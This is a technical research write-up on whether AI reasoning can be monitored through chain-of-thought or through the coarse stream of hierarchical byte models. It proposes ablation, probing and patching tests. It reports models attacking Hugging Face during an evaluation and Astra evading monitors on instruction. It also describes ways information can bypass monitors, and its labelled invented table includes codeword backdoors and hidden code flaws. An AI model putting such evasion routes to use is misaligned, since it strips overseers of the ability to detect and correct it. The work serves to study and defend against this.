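Two models could therefore behave identically while storing the same fact in completely different numbers. The training text determines where each token belongs, so a model that exchanged "cat" and "dog" in its output would immediately have a higher loss. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of models that compute in continuous vectors, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that individual vector entries do not correspond in any simple way to features a person could interpret. They also explain why developers might want models to reason without tokens: much of a written argument serves grammar and continuity, and every token requires a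 full pass through the network.

Text alone does not guarantee a human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues also require that the symbols originate in pre-training, that the model keeps to the symbols it learned there, and that nobody retrains it to use them as a different kind of data. They give the example of a system that converts its internal vectors into long passages of text and back at every step. The passages might look like ordinary prose, but training would reward the system for producing text from which it could accurately reconstruct the vectors, whatever the words appeared to mean.

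Finally, tokens leave a convenient record. A thousand tokens of English take about 4 kilobytes to store, while a thousand BLT patch vectors from one layer take about 8 megabytes. An investigator can also reread a text with a new question in mind, but can use a stored vector to answer only the questions for which someone has trained a probe. For example, Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

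### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue that a Transformer cannot do a sufficiently long chain of reasoning without writing some of it down. Their argument concerns serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before.

Suppose a Transformer has L layers. At any position, a layer reads only what the layer below it produced, at that position and earlier ones. Every step inside the network therefore leads to a higher layer, and a chain of steps ends after L of them, however long the text is. The only way back to the first layer is through a sampled token. If a problem needs D dependent steps and each takes one layer, the chain has to pass through at least

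⌈D/L⌉ − 1

tokens. With 40 layers, a problem of 400 steps needs at least nine.

Information can also bypass the tokens, because attention reads the internal states that the model caches for every earlier position. A model could compute a plan at layer 10 while processing the prompt and retrieve it at layer 11 hundreds of tokens later, without putting the plan in the text. It could not use the cache to bring the plan back to layer 1. The tokens are therefore a chokepoint for chains of more than L steps, but not for information in general.

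The nine tokens in the example could hold at most 153 bits in total, while the cached states could hold far more. Sheffield and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one pass computes thousands of bits and stores them in the cache, and the following passes only read them out. Such a model would output a few bits at a time, like any other model, but they would hardly limit it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of cached text on depth for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They counted elementary operations such as additions and multiplications instead of layers. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the longest chain between two tokens has at most

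11,322 + 20 log₂ T

operations, where T is the number of tokens in the context. Doubling the context doubles the number of cached states but adds only 20 operations to the chain. At the model's maximum context length, the total is 11,662.

The tokens in the chain also have to carry content. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* cites an experiment in which models did better on some tasks after writing meaningless filler tokens. Each extra position lets the model compute more in parallel. But a filler token is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't return an intermediate result to the first layer.

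Korbak and colleagues note that a model might write down only harmless-looking steps and do the rest internally. They also distinguish tasks for which a model needs to write its reasoning from tasks for which it merely tends to. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in both, but a clean chain of thought gives much evidence of safety only in the first. Some dangerous actions may not need long reasoning.

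The *Concrete Roadmap* bases a safety argument on this distinction. A developer would first show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought, and then show that a monitor would catch dangerous reasoning in its chain of thought. The chain of thought can leave out some of what the model computes, as long as the model cannot do anything dangerous without the parts it writes down.

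A similar argument doesn't work for the coarse stream, because the model writes and reads patch vectors within one pass. A long chain of reasoning therefore has no special need to pass through them in a readable form.

### What hierarchical models keep

BLT and H-Net still sample their output one byte at a time. Each byte holds at most 8 bits, and together the bytes form ordinary text. If a developer trained such a model to reason in writing, anyone could read its chain of thought.

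The bytes would also limit the global model much as tokens limit an ordinary Transformer. A result from the last of BLT's 32 global layers can reach the first only if the decoder writes it out as bytes and the encoder reads them. A patch of average length can carry at most 36 bits this way.

The local modules lengthen the unwritten chain only a little. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard Transformer as

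L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where d is the width and T is the number of positions. For a 16,000-byte context, this gives about 2,460 operations in BLT 8B's global model and 490 in its seven local layers, leaving out cross-attention. The total of about 2,950 is well below the 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues give as the ceiling for current open models that reason in text. H-Net's Mamba layers shouldn't change the picture much either. A much shorter parallel calculation can replace their byte-by-byte updates, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only a moderate increase in depth.

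A monitor on the coarse stream would therefore supplement reading the text. It could be most useful for reasoning that the model completes within a pass and never writes. For example, a model might settle on an answer immediately and then write a plausible justification. This would mislead someone who read only the text, but the monitor might detect from the coarse vectors that the answer came first.

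The coarse stream also shares one advantage with the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues note that developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its reasoning, so the reasoning may contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Training doesn't push the patch vectors in BLT and H-Net to look harmless either, because it shapes them through prediction. That could change if a developer trained the model against a probe.

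### How reliable written reasoning is in 2026

The strongest warning so far came from OpenAI when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this. Astra performed a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers added a hint and asked the monitor whether it had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or decide whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw the chain of thought, the actions, or both.

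Given only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, and largely closed in three of the test environments.

It remained in two others, one of which involved health questions with an added patient opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the opinion. More text would not have helped the monitor, because the text omitted the actual cause.

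The monitor did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it had access only to actions and final outputs. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers acknowledged the hint more often. But when the monitor had access to everything, it generally did worse on Astra. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text.

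More fundamentally, Astra needs to write less. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI also cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the first part of the safety argument in the *Concrete Roadmap*, because the model can do more without writing.

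Evidence from outside OpenAI is more limited. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth…* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal test in which models had to solve chains of simple arithmetic without reasoning tokens. Each step depended on earlier ones. The chains that Astra could solve half the time were about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as those GPT-4 could. This is one user's experiment, but it tests serial computation directly, and its result supports the same conclusion as OpenAI's.

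### Whether Astra's architecture is the cause

Astra's design may explain part of the change. Kahn reports that OpenAI used a looped Transformer for part of the model, meaning that the same block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token. A block of 30 layers that runs twice allows a chain of 60 steps, so looping raises L in Korbak and colleagues' argument without adding parameters.

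OpenAI has not published the details, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent…* (2026), another LessWrong post, he also said that Astra's hidden depth was not substantially greater than GPT-4's. If so, depth alone would not explain why Astra did so much better than GPT-4 on the arithmetic test. Better training may have led the model to use its layers more efficiently.

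Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of the shorter reasoning unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain a related finding, that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Those changes could still have contributed to the shorter reasoning.

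A looped model could also weaken the limit by sharing one store of cached states across all its loops. The first loop at a new token could then read what the last loop had computed at the previous token. Information would return to an earlier stage of the computation without passing through a sampled token, and the possible depth would grow with the length of the text. The arithmetic test was designed with this possibility in mind, but its author accepts that the result does not prove Astra works this way.

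According to the second LessWrong post, there is no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary model of the same depth. But a developer can increase the number of loops after training. Huginn, a research model, could make use of 64 loops even though it was trained mostly with fewer. Several of the researchers Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

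### Models that feed vectors back as input

Coconut, a method that Meta researchers introduced in 2024, removes the sampled token from part of the reasoning. An ordinary model turns its final vector hₜ into probabilities, picks a token yₜ and looks up that token's vector E(yₜ) as its next input. Coconut uses the final vector itself:

xₜ₊₁ = E(yₜ) in an ordinary model,
xₜ₊₁ = hₜ in Coconut.

The model can repeat this for several steps before it returns to writing text. Each step is another full pass through its layers, so ten steps in a 32-layer model allow a chain of 320 layers with nothing written in between. Sheffield and colleagues note that a thousand steps would make the hidden depth a thousand times that of a single pass. Gradients also flow from each step to the one before it, so training can shape the vectors into whatever form works best.

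A coarse vector has none of the constraints in the comparison above. It has a large capacity, preserves small differences, has no meaning fixed by human writing and leaves no readable record.

Continuous Autoregressive Language Models (CALM), a 2025 design, predicts one continuous vector for a group of several tokens, and a separate decoder turns that vector into text. The published version feeds the decoded tokens, rather than the vector, back as input for the next step, so the model still commits to discrete text, but less often. With groups of four tokens, up to 68 bits could return to the first layer at each step. A version that fed the vector back directly would remove the bottleneck.

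Researchers have had some success reading such vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* often recovered the expected reasoning steps by matching vectors to words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Coconut's vectors are unreadable when they calculate its depth, but they leave open whether the vectors are interpretable, citing the same kind of technique, called the logit lens.

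Commenters on the second LessWrong post informally reported similar results for looped models. Several who had worked with Huginn found they could decode its state after each loop. This may be because Huginn trains with a varying number of loops, so the state after any loop may have to serve as the output and has to stay close to a word. Another commenter tried this on Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, and found that more than 95% of tokens were the same after every loop. A monitor could concentrate on the few that changed, but many of those changes affected only the phrasing, and the decoded words did not show why the model's prediction had changed.

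These readouts are also weaker evidence than a chain of thought, because the model does not depend on them. In written reasoning, later steps have to use the words that the monitor reads. A word decoded from a vector only summarizes the vector, and the next step uses the whole vector, including anything the summary missed. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to work less well as models grow.

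The results therefore give only limited encouragement about patch vectors. The vectors in the global model never have to match a single word, because a local decoder combines each one with other inputs to produce several bytes. The nearest equivalent of the logit lens would be to run the local decoder on a vector from the middle of the global model and examine the output.

A hierarchical model could also easily adopt Coconut's approach, because its global model already takes vectors as input and produces vectors as output. A developer could feed each output back in as the next patch and run the model for many steps before it produced any text. The coarse stream would then be a much better bottleneck to monitor, because the bytes and the local modules would not be involved in those steps. But it would also be the only thing to monitor, and there would be no written reasoning to check the monitor's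 readings against.

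## How could one test a monitor placed on the coarse stream?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published results from training probes on BLT, H-Net or Bolmo, swapping their internal vectors, or applying a sparse autoencoder to them. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then try to label the features.) So nobody knows how much these models rely on the coarse stream for a particular behaviour. But their weights are public, so a researcher could find out without training a large model from scratch.

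### Choosing a model

An experiment can't detect the loss of an ability that the model never had. In Minixhofer and colleagues' comparisons of public models, the one-level H-Net XL scores 17.4% on CUTE, a benchmark of letter and word manipulation, while BLT 1B scores 37.6% and Bolmo 1B scores 60.0%. Bolmo 7B scores 78.6% on CUTE and solves 68.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 24.2% for BLT 7B. Bolmo 7B is therefore the best choice for comparing spelling with reasoning, but H-Net is still necessary for studying learned boundaries.

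LOCAL64 would be a good model to practise on. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* released its weights, and the model has no skip path from encoder to decoder. The decoder's two layers can reach back at most 127 bytes, so a fact that appears 500 bytes before the answer has to come through the global model. A test that showed otherwise would have a bug.

### Replacing the global model's output

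The simplest test is to run the model on ordinary text but replace the global output g with something uninformative, g̃, before it reaches the decoder. If h stands for the encoder's states and L for the loss, the effect is

Δ_G = L(g̃, h) − L(g, h).

The choice of g̃ can affect the result. Zeros remove all the information, and in BLT they also make the decoder's cross-attention add nothing if its layers have no constant terms. An average over many texts keeps each entry at a typical value, but differences between texts cancel out, so the average vector is usually shorter than a real one. The output from another text is realistic but contains wrong information, so the decoder may confidently predict the wrong word, which raises the loss more than having no information would. A conclusion is more trustworthy if it holds for all of these replacements.

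The average loss is weak evidence of whether a monitor would work, so the researcher should also measure specific abilities. If Bolmo could still spell words correctly with its global output replaced but could no longer solve any mathematics problems, this would support the premise that reasoning needs the global model. It would not show that unwanted behaviour also needs the global model.

A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a copy of the model to write a fixed phrase whenever the prompt contains a codeword. If the copy still wrote the phrase after the researcher removed its global output, the local modules could produce the behaviour alone, and the coarse stream would not be a bottleneck for it.

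### Cutting the skip path

Doing the same to the skip path would damage any model, because the decoder needs the bytes it has just written to finish a word. A large rise in loss would therefore not show that the skip path carries anything relevant to monitoring. The test has to keep the recent bytes and remove only the older ones.

One way is to use two texts of equal length, A and B, that end with the same k bytes but differ before that. The researcher runs the model on A and saves the global outputs, then runs the encoder on B and gives the decoder B's encoder states with A's global outputs at every position. The skip path now carries the correct recent bytes but the wrong earlier text. The mixing has to start where the texts first differ, because the decoder keeps its own memory of earlier positions.

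Repeating this test with different values of k would measure how far back the local route is useful in practice. If the loss rises when k is 50 but not when k is 500, the model uses the local route for text between 50 and 500 bytes back. For BLT 8B, this would replace the theoretical limit of 3,584 bytes with a measured distance, at least for ordinary text.

The researcher should also replace both routes at once. If Δ_S is the effect of replacing the older text in the skip path, and Δ_GS is the effect of replacing both, then

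interaction = Δ_GS − Δ_G − Δ_S.

Suppose either replacement alone raises the loss by 0.02 bits per byte, but both together raise it by 0.50. The interaction is 0.46, so each route can compensate for the loss of the other. Someone who replaced only one route at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was important.

In BLT and H-Net, the patch boundaries may differ between A and B, and the global outputs would then not line up with the bytes. The researcher can force both runs to use A's boundaries or discard pairs whose boundaries differ. In H-Net, the researcher also has to hold the boundary probabilities fixed, because they affect how the decoder receives the global outputs.

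### Equal probes on both streams

To find where a monitor could read a property, such as whether the prompt asks for malicious code, a researcher could train one probe on patch vectors and another on fine-level states, then compare their accuracy on new texts. The fine-level states should come from the encoder, since the decoder's states already contain information from the global model.

A probe on BLT 8B's patch vectors has more weights than one on its encoder states, because patch vectors are 3.2 times as wide. For a fair comparison, a random projection could reduce both to the same number of entries. Both probes should also use the same texts and positions, because the fine-level probe would otherwise have about 4.5 times as many training examples. The last byte of each patch is a sensible position in BLT. In H-Net, the comparison should use the first byte, because H-Net builds the patch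 vector from it.

The result also depends on the layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the output of the last layer, the usual choice, is often a poor one. For language models, a better fixed choice was the second normalization step at 60% of the depth, which on average achieved 86% of the improvement from searching for the best place. In BLT 8B's global model, 60% of the depth is around layer 19. A researcher who searches all 32 layers should choose the layer on one set of texts and report the accuracy on another. Otherwise, the comparison will favor the coarse stream by chance, because it has many more layers to choose from.

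Misspelled prompts would be worth including in the test, since someone could use them to avoid a monitor. Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT 8B on HellaSwag questions with random capitals, missing letters and similar noise. The model averaged 64.3%, compared with 80.6% on the clean questions, so it still understood much of the noisy text. A probe that failed on such text would miss requests the model could understand.

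A monitor's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) makes this distinction in its study of how models follow a series of rearrangements. It uses a separate method, activation patching, to find which vectors the model's predictions depend on.

### Swapping one property

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. For a hierarchical model, a researcher could use two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Answer in French" and "Answer in German". Both language names have six letters, so the rest of the text stays in the same position. The researcher then runs the French prompt but gives the decoder the global outputs from the German one, while the skip path still carries information from the French prompt.

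Let m be the log-probability of a German first word minus that of a French one. The share of the behaviour that follows the coarse stream is

F = (m_swap − m_French) / (m_German − m_French).

If m is −4 for the French prompt, 4 for the German prompt and 3 after the swap, F is 7/8. A value near 1 means the answer follows the coarse stream, and a value near 0 means it follows the local route. The researcher should measure only the first word, because after that the local modules can get the language from the text already written.

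In BLT, the local modules can't reach an instruction more than 3,584 bytes before the answer, so F should be 1 beyond that distance. A researcher can check this, and also whether F falls when the instruction is moved closer. This check can't be used on H-Net, which has no such distance.

It also helps to know at which layer the information moves to later patches. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* replaced all the vectors up to a chosen position at one layer, then repeated this at other layers. In the global model, the researcher could replace the vectors up to the patch that contains the language name. This should change the answer at early layers, but not at layers after the information has reached later patches. A monitor that reads only the newest patch has to read it at one of those later layers.

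A narrower swap tests the probe itself. If a linear probe detects German along a direction w, the researcher can change only that part of a vector v:

v′ = v + [w · (v_German − v) / ‖w‖²] w.

If swapping the whole vector changes the language but swapping only the component along w does not, the probe has found something that correlates with the property but that the model doesn't use to choose the language.

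Even if the behaviour followed the coarse stream in all of 300 independent pairs, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

### An invented set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. The middle columns show how often a behaviour occurs in the prompts designed to produce it. "Local history" means the older text in the skip path. The probes would score 50% by guessing.

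| Behaviour | Normal | Global output replaced | Local history replaced | Both replaced | F | Coarse probe | Fine-level probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the requested language | 96% | 5% | 95% | 4% | 0.97 | 98% | 70% |
| Writes a fixed phrase after a codeword | 94% | 91% | 6% | 2% | 0.03 | 97% | 99% |
| Repeats a password from the prompt | 92% | 86% | 88% | 3% | 0.50 | 96% | 97% |
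| Adds a hidden flaw to code | 80% | 8% | 11% | 2% | 0.55 | 90% | 75% |

The language results support the view that the coarse stream is a bottleneck. Removing the global output eliminates the behaviour, removing the local history does not, and the behaviour follows the coarse stream in the swap. The fine-level probe does better than chance, so the encoder contains some information about the language, but the model hardly uses it.

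The codeword results refute the claim that the coarse stream is a chokepoint, because the model hardly needs the global output to write the phrase. The coarse probe still detects the codeword 97% of the time. A monitor based on that probe might work well today, but later training could remove the codeword information from the coarse stream, and the model would still write the phrase.

The password results are ambiguous. The model can use either route, and F is halfway between them. A monitor on the coarse stream might see the password in normal use, but the behaviour doesn't depend on the password passing through that stream.

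The results for the hidden flaw have two possible explanations. The model may need the global model to plan the flaw and the local history to reproduce the right variable names, or either replacement may have left the model unable to write code at all. Checking whether the model still writes working code for harmless requests after each replacement would distinguish between these explanations.

### What happens when researchers cut a stream

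The closest published ablation, in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), used a different kind of model, a small Transformer whose internal vector is the sum of two streams. Attention writes only to the token stream, which starts from the token's identity, and the feedforward networks write only to the context stream. Both streams have a vector for every token, so neither corresponds to the coarse stream. The models had up to 29 million parameters and learned from school materials.

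After normal training, Kerce and Fox removed or corrupted one stream and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |
| Token stream replaced with random token vectors | 3.65 | 28% |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |

The model clearly depends more on the token stream. The paper describes the random vectors as more harmful than zeros, but its figures show the opposite. Random token vectors contain no correct information either, so part of the damage from zeros probably comes from giving the model an input unlike anything in its training.

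Unfamiliar input can raise a model's loss substantially even when it removes no information. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* trained a token model alongside LOCAL64. The token model's loss on code rose from 0.600 bits per byte within its training context length to 0.843 when the test windows exceeded that length. A global input of zeros is also partly unfamiliar to LOCAL64. In training, it received zeros only for the first four bytes of each 2,048-byte sequence, so it never had to continue from the middle of a text with them.

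A higher loss can also mean that the model has become overconfident. Kerce and Fox found that sharpening the attention of their trained models raised the loss by 16% to 27%, though the models still wrote sensible text. They attribute the increase to overconfidence. Before comparing losses, a researcher could correct for this by using separate text to fit one number that makes all the predicted probabilities more or less extreme.

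Retraining the decoder after the cut would make the new input familiar, but it would also teach the decoder to work without the missing route. The test would then show what the local modules could learn to do, which might be far more than they did in the original model. The same problem can arise without retraining, since Kerce and Fox cite earlier work in which models shifted computation to other components after researchers disabled one. A behaviour that survives the loss of the global output may therefore have depended on it before. This hardly matters for a safety guarantee, because a working backup is already a way around the monitor, but it matters when estimating how often the monitor would catch the behaviour in normal use. The swap test is better for that estimate because both routes stay active.

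Kerce and Fox also trained a version in which the token stream keeps the original token vectors at every layer, so both attention and the feedforward networks write to the context stream. Its loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67 for the standard version trained in the same way. A model can therefore divide work between two streams in different ways and perform about equally well. Ablation results from one H-Net checkpoint might not hold for another with the same architecture.

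For byte models, the nearest causal evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who made seven layers of an ordinary byte Transformer work on averaged vectors. They had first observed that when the model copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words. They altered the layers because, as they point out, attention patterns alone don't show whether the vectors at those positions are sufficient. But the byte-level vectors bypassed those layers, so the experiment did not force any information through the averages.

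### Do tools for the original model still work after conversion?

If a hierarchical model's global part comes from an ordinary language model, researchers may already have probes and sparse autoencoders for the original. Reusing them would save work and keep the existing feature labels. No one seems to have published a test of this.

Results from BLT give some reason for optimism. Pagnoni and colleagues initialized the global layers of a BLT model with weights from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them at a tenth of the local modules' learning rate. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 25.2% for a BLT model trained from scratch on the same amount of data and 66.3% for Llama 3.1 itself. Since guessing gives 25%, nearly all of this knowledge must have come from the original weights. But the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 83.4% to 66.6%, so the conversion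 changed the model considerably.

Keeping an ability doesn't guarantee that a probe still works, because a network can store the same information along different directions. Bolmo provides better evidence on this point. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had further training in following instructions, calculated how its weights differed from those of the base model, and added the difference to Bolmo's global layers:

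new weights = Bolmo + (trained Olmo 3 − base Olmo 3).

Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. This would be unlikely if Bolmo's global layers used very different directions from Olmo 3's, because the added weights would then act on the wrong parts of the vectors. A probe trained on Olmo 3 therefore has a good chance of working on Bolmo. However, the method does not succeed with every model, and its success is only indirect evidence about probes because it tests whether weight changes carry over.

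A probe from Olmo 3 is least certain to work in the first few layers of Bolmo's global model and should be more reliable after the fourth. When Minixhofer and colleagues trained Bolmo's encoder to imitate Olmo 3's token vectors, they compared the two after four global layers instead of at the input. This worked much better than matching the vectors at the input, which Hwang and colleagues had done in an earlier conversion. Bolmo's patch vectors could therefore differ from Olmo 3's token vectors where they enter the global model and become similar only a few layers later.

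Tools also carry over more easily if patches and tokens cover the same text. Bolmo learned to copy its tokenizer's boundaries, and *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) aligned an H-Net's boundaries with token endings before initializing its global model with a token model's weights. BLT sets patch boundaries by entropy rather than by Llama's tokens, so a probe trained on whole tokens might receive parts of words.

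To test whether a probe transfers, a researcher could apply one trained on Olmo 3 to Bolmo unchanged, and train a new probe on Bolmo for comparison. If only the new probe works, the coarse stream still contains the information but in a different form. If neither works, the information may be missing from the coarse stream. Minixhofer and colleagues continued to train Olmo 3 on Bolmo's data, with the same number of updates to its main layers. Testing the Olmo 3 probe on that model would show how much of any decline comes from extra training and how much from the conversion to bytes.

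Successful transfer would cover only the global model. Bolmo's encoder and decoder are new, so there are no existing tools for reading them.

### Checking whether training has moved the information

Training a model against a monitor can move information to places the monitor doesn't read. Suppose a developer penalizes the model whenever a probe on the coarse stream raises an alarm. The alarms may stop because the model has stopped the unwanted behaviour, or because it now represents the same information in a form the probe doesn't detect or sends it through the skip path.

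A developer could distinguish them by running the tests before and after the training, on prompts that the training did not use. If the behaviour has disappeared even when the global output or the local history comes from the original model, the training probably removed it. If the behaviour remains and a newly trained coarse probe can detect it, the information is still in the coarse stream in a different form. It would be more worrying if the behaviour remained, no new coarse probe worked and F had fallen, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.1. This would suggest that the information now travels through the local modules, especially if a fine-level probe had become more accurate.

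The developer also needs a control model given the same amount of training without the penalty. Ordinary training can also erase a readable signal, as it did in the 24-layer version of Pythia, so a drop in probe accuracy does not by itself show that the penalty caused it. The comparison should include patch boundaries, because a learned boundary predictor could also adapt to the penalty.

The new probes and test prompts must stay out of training. If the developer penalizes the model for what they detect and then reuses them, they may have the same problem as the original monitor.

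## Can a model be built whose coarse stream cannot be bypassed, and at what cost?

Yes, several published designs send all information from earlier patches through the coarse stream. The largest does about as well on standard benchmarks as a token model with the same compute, but it needs about a third more parameters. These designs prevent bypasses only between patches, and the coarse stream can still be wide and hard to read.

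### Conditions for a strict chokepoint

Suppose a model divides "The cat sat." into "The ", "cat " and "sat.". The coarse stream is a strict chokepoint if the first two patches can affect the letters of "sat." only through the vector that the global model supplies for that patch. Four conditions together guarantee this:

1. The encoder reads only the bytes of one patch when it forms that patch's vector.
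2. No skip path carries fine-level states from earlier patches to the decoder.
3. The decoder starts afresh in each patch, without a running state or an attention window that extends into earlier ones.
4. A rule outside the model sets the patch boundaries.

Let X be the earlier patches, u the bytes already present in the current patch, g the vector from the global model and Y the next byte. Under these conditions Y depends on X only through g and u, so

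I(X; Y | u) ≤ I(X; g | u).

Given the bytes in the current patch, the next byte depends on earlier text only through g. A monitor can therefore cover every route from earlier patches by reading one vector per patch, provided it reads that vector at the output of the global model.

The conditions on the encoder and the skip path partly overlap. An encoder that reads across patches creates no bypass if its states go only to the global model. Restricting the encoder to one patch still helps, because each incoming vector then contains information about that patch alone, so an alarm on the vector points to that patch's text. The condition on boundaries matters because a learned boundary predictor could pass information through where it places them.

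### What stays open

The decoder still reads the bytes already written in the current patch, which is at most three bytes if patches are four bytes long. If patches end at spaces, there is no limit, because a model can write a long string without a space. A string of 400 hexadecimal digits holds 1,600 bits, and a decoder could write all of it from a single vector of 1,024 numbers, which has a nominal capacity of 16,384 bits. The message would pass through the coarse stream, but the monitor would have only one vector in which to detect it. An operator could prevent this by setting a maximum patch length.

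In a strict design such as basic MegaByte, the model cannot use its generated text to bypass the coarse stream internally. But the text also leaves the model, and if a program saves it to a file or another model acts on it, a monitor on the coarse stream has no access to what happens next.

The decoder can also do further computation on whatever g contains. A strict chokepoint ensures that the information a decision depends on passes through the coarse stream, but the decoder might combine that information into a decision only afterwards.

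### A word-based model that meets the conditions

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth et al., 2025) describes a model from Aleph Alpha that meets all four conditions. The model splits text after each space or similar character, and an encoder condenses each word separately into one vector. The global model uses the vectors so far to produce a single vector for the next word, and the decoder spells that word out. The decoder receives this vector and the raw letters already written in the word, but none of the encoder's states. The encoder reads each word in both directions, so its states would expose letters that the decoder has yet to predict.

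In the largest version, the encoder and decoder each have four layers and 55 million parameters, while the global model has 36 layers and 9.2 billion parameters. With words of about six bytes, the encoder and decoder together do roughly 8% of the computation, which is similar to their share in BLT 8B.

Neitemeier and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary token model from scratch on the same 1.2 trillion bytes of English. They chose the model sizes so that both needed the same compute per document. The averages in this table come from their published scores.

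| | Word-based model | Token model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9.3B | 7.0B |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| LAMBADA, OpenAI version | 73.8% | 67.9% |
| Average of all 17 scores | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Average without the four LAMBADA scores | 47.9% | 48.3% |

The word-based model leads on average only because of LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage and so suits a model that predicts whole words. It is slightly behind on the other tests. The LAMBADA result is still informative because the missing word usually depends on something much earlier in the passage. That information had to pass through the single vector for the last word, and enough of it evidently did.

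These results leave harder tasks untested. Both models scored too close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU for the comparison to reveal a loss in difficult reasoning. The training documents were at most 16,384 bytes long, and the published scores do not include code generation or exact copying from long texts.

The choice of boundary rule had a clearer effect on performance. When Neitemeier and colleagues replaced the splits at spaces with a cut after every eight bytes in a version with about a billion parameters, its HellaSwag score fell from 46.5% to 43.8% and its LAMBADA score from 64.6% to 57.3%, though the fixed rule makes a monitor's coverage more predictable. Splitting at spaces also works badly for Chinese, but the researchers report promising results with a splitter based on the Unicode standard.

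The condition on boundaries is weaker during generation, because the decoder itself writes the marker that ends each word. Training teaches it to do this after a space, but the architecture does not force it to. An operator could apply the splitting rule to the output and ignore markers in the wrong place.

### What the chokepoint costs apart from the shortening

A hierarchical model's global model works on fewer positions than an ordinary model does, and its decoder may lose direct access to earlier text. Either difference could hurt performance. An experiment in an older design separates their effects.

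*Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae et al., 2024) groups ordinary tokens into blocks of four. It joins the four token vectors end to end, runs a Transformer over the blocks, and passes the result to a second Transformer that generates the next four tokens. The second Transformer processes each block independently, so the vector it receives is its only source of information about earlier blocks.

When Ho and colleagues set the block length to one, the global part no longer shortened the text, and the model differed from an ordinary Transformer only in that its upper layers could not attend to earlier tokens. Its loss stayed close to the ordinary model's, and it generated text twice as fast. The loss rose steadily as the blocks became longer, so most of the increase in loss in this design came from shortening the text rather than from the chokepoint.

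With blocks of four tokens, a Block Transformer needed substantially more parameters than an ordinary model to reach a similar loss. With 302 million parameters, not counting the tables of token vectors, it had a training loss of 2.445 per token, compared with 2.224 for an ordinary model of the same size. It needed 1.2 billion parameters to get below the ordinary model's loss, reaching 2.188. This larger model still produced text 12 to 16 times as fast as the ordinary model, because its upper layers have almost no stored states to fetch from memory.

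The Block Transformer could still use distant text despite the bottleneck. Its predictions on books kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens, and it did about as well as ordinary models at finding one fact hidden in a long document. Ho and colleagues also converted an ordinary model into a Block Transformer with about 10% of the original training steps and recovered nearly all of the performance.

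They got the best results when the global and local parts had equal numbers of parameters. Half of the parameters then act on the vector after it leaves the global model, so a probe at the exit could miss a lot of computation.

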